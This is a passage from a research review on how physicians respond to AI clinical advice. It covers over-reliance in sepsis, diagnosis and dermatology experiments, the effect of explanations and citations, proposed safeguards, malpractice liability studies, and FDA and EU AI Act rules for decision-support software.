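Physicians looked at the AI screen more in those cases, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one place) compared with 704 for safe advice. The explanations received an average of 94 fixations, compared with 75 for safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers attribute the extra attention almost entirely to the recommendation itself. But if the explanation averages are for each of the four explanations, the explanations account for about 76 of the 258 extra fixations, or 29%. The researchers acknowledge that the sample was too small to detect a difference of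 this size. The study therefore gives no evidence that the explanations helped, but it doesn't rule it out.

How much doctors look at an explanation is also an imperfect measure of how much they think about it. A doctor may recognize a useless explanation at a glance, or stare at one because it is confusing. As in the earlier experiment, the ratings were a poor guide to behavior, because physicians did not look more at the explanations they considered more useful.

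*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025) describes 228 decisions that physicians made in simulated cases with safe and unsafe AI advice. Physicians changed their prescription in 105 of them (46%) after seeing the recommendation. They stopped unsafe recommendations more often than safe ones, but missed some unsafe ones. The physicians who missed the largest number tended to have initial doses further from the group's average, though this link was not statistically significant.

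Counting refusals leaves out the doctors who moved only part of the way. For this, the eye-tracking study used a measure of influence:

influence = (final dose − first dose) / (advised dose − first dose)

A value of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. Suppose she first chooses a vasopressor dose of 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute, the unsafe advice is 0.9, and she settles on 0.3. The influence is only 0.25 and she has refused the advice, yet she has tripled the dose. A safety study should therefore judge the final prescription as well as whether the doctor accepted the recommendation.

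### Better decisions than the advice itself

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, judged the final decisions. Their newer model finds the 100 moments in past patients' records most similar to the current patient's, groups them by treatment, and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate. With 12 possible treatments, an even split would leave about eight moments for each.

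The model's advice scored better overall than the doctors' actual treatment in the records of 6,928 patients, based on the same kind of estimate that Jeter's team had criticised. Its advantage shrank significantly, and may have reversed, for patients with many abnormal results and for those whose plausible treatments differed widely. Past records are least informative about these patients, who are also the ones doctors are most likely to want advice about.

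The team then gave 228 American critical care physicians up to six such cases. The physicians saw one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Each also decided one case without advice. Five experts had rated every possible treatment without seeing the AI's advice, and a decision counted as optimal if the chosen treatment had the highest rating.

| Advice shown | Optimal decisions | Expected if physicians had always followed the advice |
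|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid, but no format was significantly better than no advice. The large gap between 56.3% and 31.8% mostly shows that the physicians were wise not to follow the advice blindly. The gain over 47.1% is what matters to a hospital, and it could be due to chance.

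Sivaraman and colleagues think the single recommendation helped because physicians adapted it. When the recommendation was poor, 38.8% chose a neighbouring treatment, such as the same fluid with one step more or less vasopressor, compared with 25.5% of those without advice. This increase was not statistically significant by itself. Those neighbouring treatments were optimal far more often than more distant ones, but a neighbouring treatment can only be a good choice when the advice is nearly right. Physicians also adopted the exact recommendation more often than they would have chosen it unaided, and this increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice, which suggests some over-reliance.

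A few physicians said the advice had made them think harder. One felt as if someone were watching and judging the decision. If thinking harder was the main benefit, a second look at the case without AI might work just as well, but the experiment had no group that did this.

### From simulated patients to the bedside

In 2023, Nagendran and colleagues said a prospective evaluation of the AI Clinician was under way. In October 2026, Sivaraman and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear whether such systems would improve decisions in practice. They noted that earlier evaluations, including a 2025 study of when to start vasopressin, had used past records to test the advice.

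Clinicians want a trial before they follow the advice, but a trial can show little benefit unless they follow it. A trial could randomly assign patients to doctors who see the advice or doctors who don't, and compare deaths without classifying each decision as accepted or rejected. But partial acceptance would still shrink the measured benefit. Suppose that following the advice completely would lower the death rate from 20% to 16%, and that doctors who move a quarter of the way toward the advice get a quarter of the benefit. The difference would shrink from four percentage points to one. The number of patients a trial needs grows roughly with the inverse square of the difference, so this trial would need about 16 times as many.

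## What happens when the advice is wrong

In the sepsis simulations, physicians stopped unsafe doses more often than safe ones but did not stop all the unsafe ones. Other researchers have also planted errors in the advice, or counted the errors a real model made.

### Labels that the patients' recoveries contradicted

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians would learn from their own patients that an AI was wrong. Across two experiments on an invented disease, 223 physicians recruited online each saw 60 imaginary patients, one at a time. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

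The labels had no bearing on whether patients recovered. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it was useless. Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates.

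| Experiment | Label | Patients given the drug | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the drug works | Highly sensitive | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| 1: the drug works | Less sensitive | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| 2: the drug is useless | Highly sensitive | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| 2: the drug is useless | Less sensitive | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, physicians' response to the AI's labels produced some of the evidence that seemed to confirm them. An average physician gave the drug to about 27 of the 30 patients labeled "highly sensitive" and 17 of the 30 others. About 19 patients in the first group would recover, compared with 14 in the second. A physician who only counted recoveries would conclude that the AI was right, although the difference came entirely from her own prescribing. To notice the mistake, she had to compare only the treated patients, who recovered equally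 often under both labels.

That can't explain the second experiment, where about 21 patients in each group would recover whatever the physician did. Perhaps the physicians remembered the recoveries that followed the drug and overlooked the others. In both experiments, their ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70, the recovery rate with the drug, as if they had not subtracted the patients who would have recovered anyway.

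In the first experiment, neither the physicians' general attitude to AI nor their rating of this system's reliability was related to how often they prescribed the drug.

The effect may have little to do with AI. An earlier experiment by the same researchers found a similar pattern among members of the public, who were not told that the labels came from an AI. Neither experiment on physicians included a group that saw no labels, or one that saw labels from a colleague.

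Vinas and colleagues also accept that following the labels may have been sensible. The physicians knew nothing else about the disease, and most doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. But these reasons justify the physicians' prescribing better than their final ratings, which they gave after seeing 60 outcomes.

In real practice, clinicians have more information about each patient, but they get slower and less complete feedback. A psychiatrist who avoids every drug that a genetic report marks red never finds out how her patients would have done on those drugs.

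### Less trust in wrong advice, but frequent acceptance

The physicians in that experiment had to work out for themselves that the AI was wrong. In a pilot study, *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) told participants after every case whether the AI had been correct. The 68 participants (59 nurses and 9 physicians) each read 21 short cases with a diagnosis and recommendation from an LLM, 10 of them correct and 11 deliberately wrong. They accepted or rejected the advice and rated their trust in it before they learned the answer and gained or lost 10 points.

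In a study by Choudhury and colleagues, participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and 568 of 680 correct ones (84%). They trusted the wrong recommendations 0.77 points less on a seven-point scale. The researchers conclude that lower trust in wrong advice does not mean that users will reject it.

Participants trusted wrong advice less than correct advice and accepted it much less often. Even those who were only half convinced had to either accept or reject the advice. The trust score included a question about how likely participants were to act on the advice, so it measured intention as well as attitude.

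More worryingly, the feedback seems to have helped little. The advice was wrong more than half the time, yet participants accepted about two-thirds of it. The first four recommendations were all correct, which may have made a good first impression. Of the 68 participants, 28 accepted the first wrong one. Trust then declined over the remaining cases in only one of the two sets.

The study had no unaided group, so it can't show how many participants would have made the same mistakes without the AI. Most participants were nurses, who contribute to assessment and triage but don't usually make the diagnosis. In one set, participants had only 45 seconds per case, and the researchers counted 50 missing decisions as rejections. Excluding these raises the acceptance rate for wrong advice to 52%.

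### Heat maps and citations beside a wrong diagnosis

Unlike these two experiments, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an explanation helps people catch an error. In the study, 457 American hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. Some of the AI's advice came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model, which could have revealed that a biased model was relying on the wrong parts of the image.

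Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Biased advice lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heat maps and 9.1 points with them, but the difference between the two drops could be due to chance. A heat map can accurately show which parts of an image the model used and still fail to alert the clinician to bad advice, because the clinician has to interpret the highlighted area and know which parts the model should have used.

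Clinicians should find text from a guideline easier to judge. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with CORA, a system that searches skin disease guidelines and a textbook before an LLM answers. It can repeat the search up to twice if the passages it finds seem insufficient.

In the study, 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone. They then saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

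The table covers the questions on which either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both.

| | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept her own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians who thought that a citation supported CORA's wrong answer gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage about the right disease or drug can seem to support an answer without establishing it, and argue that such a passage may be more dangerous than no citation.

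The citations may not have caused the difference. The physicians rated them after seeing CORA's answer, so those it had already persuaded may have been more willing to call a passage supportive. The questions with misleading passages may also have been harder. To separate these possible causes, Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or only cover the same topic.

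Scepticism also led physicians to reject good advice. When they disagreed with CORA and no citation seemed supportive, they correctly kept their own answer 23 times but missed 33 corrections. CORA was right twice as often as the physicians in these disagreements. The study's counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of 736 decisions (87.5%), so physicians would have scored about five percentage points higher if they had copied every answer.

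Physicians became more accurate on average with CORA's advice, but wrong advice led some to give up a correct diagnosis. According to the same counts, their accuracy rose from 73% to 90% when CORA was right and fell from 52% to 34% when it was wrong.

### A model that shows its searches

Some newer systems show the steps they took to reach an answer as well as the sources they found. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of OpenAI's model o3. The "agentic" version could search the literature, use clinical calculators and analyse images, and it displayed these steps. The "reasoning" version wrote out its reasoning but had no tools. Three physicians ranked the answers of both versions and of the older GPT-4o on 315 cases, but made no decisions about patients' care.

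The physicians preferred the agentic version's reasoning in 84% of cases. In one case, a woman had a racing heartbeat and poorly controlled asthma. The reasoning version recommended adenosine, the usual first drug. The agentic version also considered adenosine, but then found a guideline warning that it can dangerously narrow the airways of people with asthma, and recommended verapamil instead. This reason for unusual advice is useful because a doctor can check both the warning and the patient's history.

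Yan and colleagues counted a wrong answer ranked first as over-reliance and a right answer ranked second or third as aversion. They report percentages and counts, which can be used to estimate the totals.

| | Agentic version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance: wrong answers ranked first | 49 of about 205 (23.9%) | 67 of about 245 (27.4%) |
| Aversion: right answers not ranked first | 5 of about 110 (4.6%) | 37 of about 70 (52.9%) |

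These figures are hard to interpret because they come from rankings, though they seem to strongly support showing the model's tools. If all three answers to a case were wrong, one still had to be ranked first, even though the physician might have rejected all three in practice. If two versions gave the same right answer, the one ranked second was counted as a case of aversion. The reasoning version's 52.9% may therefore mostly reflect how often the agentic version ranked above it.

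The agentic version also ranked higher partly because its answers were better. Another LLM graded it correct in 35% of cases, compared with about 22% for the reasoning version. The visible steps did not always help, because in 15 of the 50 cases where physicians rejected the agentic reasoning, the model had found relevant evidence but misapplied it.

In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) recommend that developers and users stop asking models for written reasons. They argue that prose resembling human thought encourages people to treat the model as a superior thinker and defer to it. They did not test this with an experiment, and they accept that such prose does not necessarily increase deference. Their objection is convincing for a model's account of its own thinking, but it applies less to a guideline that the model found and the doctor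 can open.

### Lay people and physicians judging skin images

Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared the effects of AI explanations on 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. Participants diagnosed skin conditions from images. Some saw only the AI's prediction, while others also saw an explanation written by an LLM or pictures of similar conditions.

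DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that when the AI was wrong, lay people's accuracy fell by 21.1% with a written explanation and 14.6% with the prediction alone. When the AI was right, written explanations raised their accuracy by 13.4%, more than the other displays did. The explanations made lay people follow the AI more in both cases, and often made them more confident in a wrong answer. Lay people also found vague or generic explanations more convincing, according to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*.

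The physicians resisted wrong advice much better. AI improved their accuracy by 25.8% with the prediction alone and 17.7% with a written explanation. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that they performed best without an explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant. The explanations made the physicians' confidence a better guide to whether they were right, which could be useful if it prompts a doubtful doctor to order a biopsy or ask a specialist.

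Specialists may get more from an explanation in their own terms. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that such explanations raised dermatologists' trust and confidence. In a later experiment, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists were also more accurate when the AI explained its prediction. In the published version, their balanced accuracy was 79.9% with the prediction alone and 82.7% with explanations. The average gain was small, and although 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

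Dermatologists can also rely on AI too little. In a study by Küper and colleagues (2025), which Choudhury and colleagues summarise, 223 dermatologists classified skin images with AI advice. They followed correct advice more often than incorrect advice, but mostly relied on their own judgement. Warning such doctors about automation bias would probably do them more harm than good.

### Why the results differ

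Reviews of this research have not found that explanations have a consistent effect. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, by Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, covered ten studies up to March 2023. Explanations increased trust in five, had mixed effects in two and made no clear difference in three. In one of the studies, with 41 physicians and pharmacists, explanations made participants more inclined to accept advice about chemotherapy but did not help them identify wrong advice.

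More detailed explanations aren't a reliable solution either. In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024) gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed displays for breast ultrasound images, from a diagnosis alone to the tumour's likely location with confidence levels. Neither trust nor accuracy rose steadily with more explanation. But everyone saw the displays in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have affected the result.

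Experience seems to protect clinicians only when it applies to the task. Primary care physicians resisted wrong advice about skin images better than lay people did, because they could compare the explanation with what they knew and saw. In the experiments by Vinas and colleagues, physicians made the same mistake as the public, but the disease was invented, so their medical knowledge did not help.

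Among doctors, the pattern is less clear. In the melanoma study, the benefit of explanations was unrelated to dermatologists' experience. In the nurse-dominant pilot, participants with more than ten years' experience showed a larger difference in trust between right and wrong advice, but this came from an exploratory analysis. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe an X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues with 117 internal and emergency medicine physicians and 106 radiologists. Marks on the X-ray improved the diagnoses of the internal and emergency medicine physicians but did not measurably improve those of the radiologists. The non-radiologists probably had more to gain from being shown where to look.

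The task also matters, mainly because some advice is easier to check. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a single-author review of studies selected by hand, found the best results in tasks where the AI points to something visible. In a large Swedish trial of breast screening, AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. In a trial of open-ended diagnosis, physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

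A radiologist can judge whether a spot marked by the software matters, but nothing prompts her to look when the software marks nothing. Sánchez describes evidence that readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI missed a cancer. Treatment advice is often harder to check than a marked spot or a missed one, because the right choice depends on what would happen to the patient under the alternative.

Error rates also differ widely between studies. CORA's answers were wrong in about one in eight decisions, while the nurses and physicians in the pilot saw wrong advice in more than half of their cases. Frequent errors should make clinicians more suspicious, but they also create more opportunities for harm. In the CORA study, the gain from right answers (about 16 percentage points) and the loss from wrong ones (about 18) would cancel out if the system were right in 53% of decisions. This assumes physicians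 would respond to a much less accurate system in the same way, which they might not.

A system that is usually right may be right less often when its advice departs from usual practice, and a doctor who has learned to trust it on ordinary cases would then be badly prepared for the unusual ones.

Finally, the experiments measured different things. Choudhury and colleagues counted every wrong recommendation that participants accepted, including those where they might have made the same mistake alone. Chanda and colleagues counted only right answers that physicians gave up. The second measure comes closer to capturing the harm that the advice itself causes.

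### Deciding before seeing the advice

One remedy is to have doctors commit to a decision before they see the AI's advice. In Xu and colleagues' dermatology experiments, people relied more on the AI when they saw its explanation before forming their own view, according to HospiMedica. A doctor who already has an opinion can notice when the AI's advice differs and ask why.

Having physicians answer before they see the AI's advice doesn't remove the problem. All the physicians in the CORA study did this, and they still gave up 17 of 48 right answers when CORA was wrong. The study had no group that saw CORA's answer first, so it can't show how many more right answers they would have given up that way.

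Working through every case before seeing the software's recommendation takes the doctor more time. She may also become attached to her first answer. The physicians in the CORA study kept a wrong answer in 61 of the 171 cases where CORA offered the right one.

A hospital could ask clinicians to record their own decision before they see the AI's advice. To limit the extra work, it could do this only when a mistake would be serious or hard to reverse, such as before an operation or treatment with a toxic drug. The hospital could also use these records to measure how often the advice changed a right decision into a wrong one.

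### Showing the system's record and the evidence against its advice

The system could also show how often it has been right on similar cases. The pilot with mostly nurses tested a crude version of this by telling participants the result of each case, and they still accepted half of the wrong advice. But they had to keep count in their heads, and a display such as "right in 3 of the last 8 cases" might have worked better. In the myeloma experiment, information about the model's accuracy and training data changed physicians' ratings more than their choices, but the physicians saw it only after the prediction.

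Such a record would have exposed the false labels in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues, provided it separated treated from untreated patients.

It is hard to find enough similar cases to judge unusual advice. If a system was right in 8 of 10 such cases, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%, which is too wide a range to guide a decision. Including 200 patients narrows the range but brings in people who are less similar to the patient being treated. Someone also has to establish what the right treatment was for each of them, which is often impossible from records alone.

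Showing doctors evidence against the advice would give them something more specific to consider. The results with CORA suggest this could work, because physicians who saw no supporting citation kept 23 of their 25 right answers. But those physicians also rejected CORA's right answer in 33 of 50 cases, so contrary evidence, which exists for almost every treatment, might make doctors reject right and wrong advice alike.

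Rosenbacke and colleagues describe related ideas from a British team that interviewed physicians and pharmacists and then designed screens with eight of them. The screens would offer alternative recommendations that challenge the user's assumptions, or prompt the user to confirm a decision before it takes effect. The team had found that clinicians skipped explanations that slowed them down or seemed redundant, and sometimes used them only to confirm a first impression. Clinicians could easily treat extra warnings the same way.

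Chanda and colleagues suggest a narrower warning that may have fewer drawbacks. The system would indicate when its search had found little, and whether a passage proves the answer or is only about the same subject. This would target the mistake made by the physicians in their study. But it would require software that can distinguish proof from related material, and the Munich fact-checker missed more than half of the false claims in its tumour board answers.

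### Training and practice without AI

The evidence so far on teaching doctors how AI fails is discouraging. Sánchez describes a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy were still misled by a model's wrong advice, which shows that a course is not enough protection by itself. Because all of the physicians had received the training, the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

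As Qian Yang argued, a general lesson about AI does not show a doctor whether the advice for a particular patient is wrong. In the antidepressant experiment, the prescribers most familiar with machine learning followed the advice less but did not choose better drugs. Doctors might learn more from practice cases with planted errors, each explained afterward, than from a lecture. Vinas and colleagues did not compare specialties, but they suggest that doctors with strong training in clinical research may be more inclined to test a classification against their patients' results.

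Clinicians also need to keep the skills they use to check the AI. Sánchez cites a study of colonoscopy in which doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of unassisted examinations before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods, so other changes may have contributed. If AI caused the decline, regular sessions without it might prevent the loss of skill, but patients examined in those sessions would go without AI assistance, which raised detection from 40.4% to 54.8% in a randomised trial.

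## Who is responsible when unusual advice is followed

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, asked when American law would hold a doctor liable if a patient comes to harm after the doctor follows or refuses an AI system's advice. In their example, a woman with ovarian cancer is about to start bevacizumab, a drug that limits a tumour's blood supply. The standard dose is 15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight every three weeks, but her hospital's AI system recommends 75. Dai and Singh (2021) give the doses from this example in *AI on Call*.

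To prove malpractice, a patient has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that this caused the injury. Traditionally, the standard of care is the skill and knowledge that other doctors normally apply. Experts for each side testify about what the standard required, and a jury decides which to believe.

### Eight outcomes for one dose

Price and colleagues varied the AI's advice, whether it was right for the patient, and whether the doctor followed it. In the table, a doctor who refuses the advice gives the other dose.

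| The AI's advice | Doctor follows it | Doctor refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, right for her | No harm | Harm, liable |
| Standard dose, wrong for her | Harm, not liable | No harm |
| High dose, right for her | No harm | Harm, not liable |
| High dose, wrong for her | Harm, liable | No harm |

The doctor is liable only when she departs from standard care and the patient is harmed. If she refuses a high dose that would have helped, the patient does worse, but the doctor has done what most of her colleagues would do.

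Suppose the system recommends the high dose for 100 women and is right about 80 of them. A doctor who always follows the recommendation harms 20 patients and could be liable to all 20. A doctor who always refuses it leaves 80 patients worse off, four times as many, but is liable to none of them.

Price and colleagues concluded that the safest legal use of medical AI is to confirm what a doctor already plans to do, according to AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*. Radiology Business reports that they regretted this because doctors may then reject advice that could improve care. They expected the law to change gradually and, in a passage quoted by HealthExec, predicted that doctors will be able to cite AI advice to defend a departure from standard care well before courts hold anyone liable for ignoring such advice.

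The table makes the standard of care look more rigid than it is, because five times the usual dose is an extreme departure. Experts may well consider a smaller change for a frail patient reasonable.

### How potential jurors judged the doctor

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this analysis on potential jurors. In March 2020, the researchers recruited a nationally representative sample of American adults and gave each person one of four versions of the ovarian cancer case to read. The AI recommended either 900 mg of a chemotherapy drug or a nonstandard 4,500 mg, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

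In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts usually appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion often decides the case.

| Advice and decision | Dose given | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German physicians | German public |
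|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, accepted | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Nonstandard, accepted | High | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard, rejected | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Standard, rejected | High | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

(The paper prints the physicians' highest rating as 60.07, evidently a slip for 6.07.)

In 2020, Americans rated a doctor who gave the standard dose at 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if it had not, a difference of 1.22 points for the same treatment and the same injury. Going against the AI lowered the rating of a doctor who gave the high dose by just as much. Giving the standard dose instead of the high one raised ratings by only 0.68 points. These people cared more about whether the doctor had followed the AI than about whether the treatment was standard.

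That contradicts the prediction that refusing unusual advice is the safe choice. Tobia and colleagues conclude that malpractice law may not hold back personalised medicine and could even encourage it.

Tacconelli and colleagues say their American results confirm this pattern. The four ratings come in the same order, but the effect of the AI's agreement shrank from 1.22 points to 0.42. People may have become more familiar with AI's mistakes by 2023, or small wording changes may have mattered. Either way, the earlier figure now looks too high.

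They also describe accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice as "statistically equivalent". Their margin for equivalence was half a standard deviation, or about 0.8 points among the Americans, which is larger than the 0.71-point gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice. The confidence intervals are more helpful, because they rule out an advantage of more than about 0.36 points for accepting nonstandard advice among the American public. Among German physicians, the advantage could be as large as 0.67 points.

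The physicians rated accepting the high dose as highly as accepting the standard one, which should reassure a German doctor who follows unusual advice. But these physicians came from four academic hospitals and may be more open to new treatments than court-appointed experts are.

Unlike jurors, participants in both experiments heard no testimony and did not deliberate. An oncologist's testimony that five times the usual dose was reckless could easily outweigh a half-point difference in ratings. A reasonableness rating is also not a verdict, although most malpractice claims settle, and lawyers negotiate based on the verdict they expect.

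Tobia and colleagues excluded about a third of their participants, mostly for failing comprehension questions. That left 761 people who had read about a doctor accepting advice and 595 who had read about one rejecting it. The results held when the researchers analyzed all participants.

### Radiologists who disagreed with the software

Research on missed diagnoses shows a similar penalty for disagreeing with AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or a chest abnormality. For the brain bleed, just over 56% sided with the patient when the case involved no AI. Half did so when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it.

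When the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's negative results were wrong reduced the share who sided with the patient against the radiologist from half to a third. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks people tend to assume that AI gets everything right and are more forgiving once they learn that it doesn't.

In a later experiment by the same group, 282 mock jurors judged a radiologist who had overruled a correct AI warning of a brain bleed. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, nearly 75% thought he had failed in his duty when he read the scan only once, after the warning, compared with 53% when he had also read it beforehand without the AI. He made the same mistake in both versions, so the jurors evidently gave him credit for forming his own opinion first.

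By the time of the trial, everyone knows that the brain bleed was there and the AI was right, but usually nobody can show that a dose the patient never received would have saved them. The penalty for refusing unusual treatment advice is therefore probably smaller than these studies suggest.

Fear of the penalty could still change what doctors do. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, warns that radiologists may avoid disagreeing with the AI and order more tests, which cost money and worry patients. Some psychiatrists interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* had the same concern about software that predicts suicide. They asked how they would defend themselves if they wrongly judged a flagged patient to be safe.

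### Few court decisions to go by

These experiments matter partly because courts have decided so few cases on medical AI. Price and colleagues found essentially no case law in 2019, and in September 2026 Tacconelli and colleagues still described the number of real negligence cases as insufficient. *Medical malpractice liability in large language model artificial intelligence* therefore draws on older cases in which doctors relied on third parties' medical guidance, and proposes that LLM developers share liability with physicians.

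Sara Gerke, a co-author of the 2019 analysis, says in Medical Economics (2025) that most of the burden currently falls on physicians and hospitals. Her team held focus groups with 18 American and European surgeons, who generally accepted that the final responsibility was theirs even when they used AI. They did not yet consider AI part of the standard of care, but many expected it to become so, which would make it harder to defend a doctor who ignores the software.

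Hospitals have their own duties, such as validating a tool, training staff and auditing how the tool is used. A hospital's contract with the developer can also determine in advance who pays if there is a legal claim.

### The American test for software that explains itself

In the United States, an explanation can determine whether a regulator examines the software at all. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision support software out of the legal definition of a medical device, according to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). In the version of this guidance dated 29 January, the FDA (2026) lists the four conditions that the software must meet:

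1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from devices.
2. It works with medical information, such as entries in the record, published studies and guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing her judgement.
4. Its purpose includes enabling her to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that she does not rely primarily on them.

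Software that meets all four criteria is not a medical device, so the FDA does not check its accuracy before doctors use it. Finding its mistakes is then largely up to the clinician.

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by describing in plain language how the software works, what data it is based on and how well it performed in validation. The doctor should also see which facts about the patient the software used and which were missing. The guidance is not binding, and developers may satisfy the law in other ways.

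Under the 2026 revision, the FDA will not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The FDA also moved the exclusion of time-critical decisions from the third condition to the fourth, on the grounds that a hurried doctor cannot review a recommendation. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) points out that this move leaves the FDA's approach unchanged, and that the agency still hasn't defined "time-critical". A sepsis alarm is a device under the guidance, and a system that recommends vasopressor doses in intensive care would probably be one too.

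### A tool that cites papers and a tool that reads genes

Two of the FDA's examples show what a tool that cites literature has to display to avoid being classified as a device. Both tools rank approved treatments by searching a database of clinical studies. The cancer tool is not a device because it gives the doctor the full study reports, a summary of each study's strength, the studies that best match the patient, and the warnings from the drug's label. The depression tool is a device because it leaves out the full reports and does not identify the closest studies or the warnings.

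An LLM that cites papers could meet the same standard, but unusual advice makes this harder. Software that recommends only the high dose of bevacizumab could not easily use the concession for single recommendations, because the standard dose is also clinically appropriate. Listing both doses would be safer. The FDA also expects the information behind a recommendation to come from well-understood and accepted sources, and a few case reports may not qualify.

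On a strict reading of the word "basis", the law requires something close to a faithful explanation of how the software reached its recommendation, and few developers of LLMs can show that they provide one. The papers that Watson for Oncology displayed had not produced its ranking, so showing them would not reveal the basis of the recommendation, however complete the reports were.

Whether the FDA considers a genetic tool a device can depend more on the form of its data than on its explanation. Software that reads a file of variants from a gene sequencer and recommends approved drugs is a device, because the FDA regards a genetic sequence as a pattern. Software that lists the approved lung cancer drugs for an authorised EGFR test result typed in by a doctor need not be one. Both could recommend the same drug and give the same mutation as the reason. The distinction is sensible, because the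 second tool starts from a result that an authorised test has already interpreted. Software that grades rare variants itself, as HemaGuide does, would probably need FDA oversight.

### What the European Union will require

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates such software more directly. In Europe, most software that recommends treatments counts as a medical device that an outside body must assess, which also makes it "high-risk" under the Act. Article 13 requires developers to give hospitals instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and help users interpret its output. Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its advice. Article 26 requires hospitals to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

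The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the Act may be narrower than patients expect. It entitles people to an explanation of the AI's role in certain decisions that seriously affect them, but only for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. These include classifying emergency calls and triaging emergency patients, but not treatment recommendations in general. A patient could therefore ask for an explanation of the role played by software like the Copenhagen system that listened for cardiac arrests, but the woman with ovarian cancer would probably have no such right under this article.

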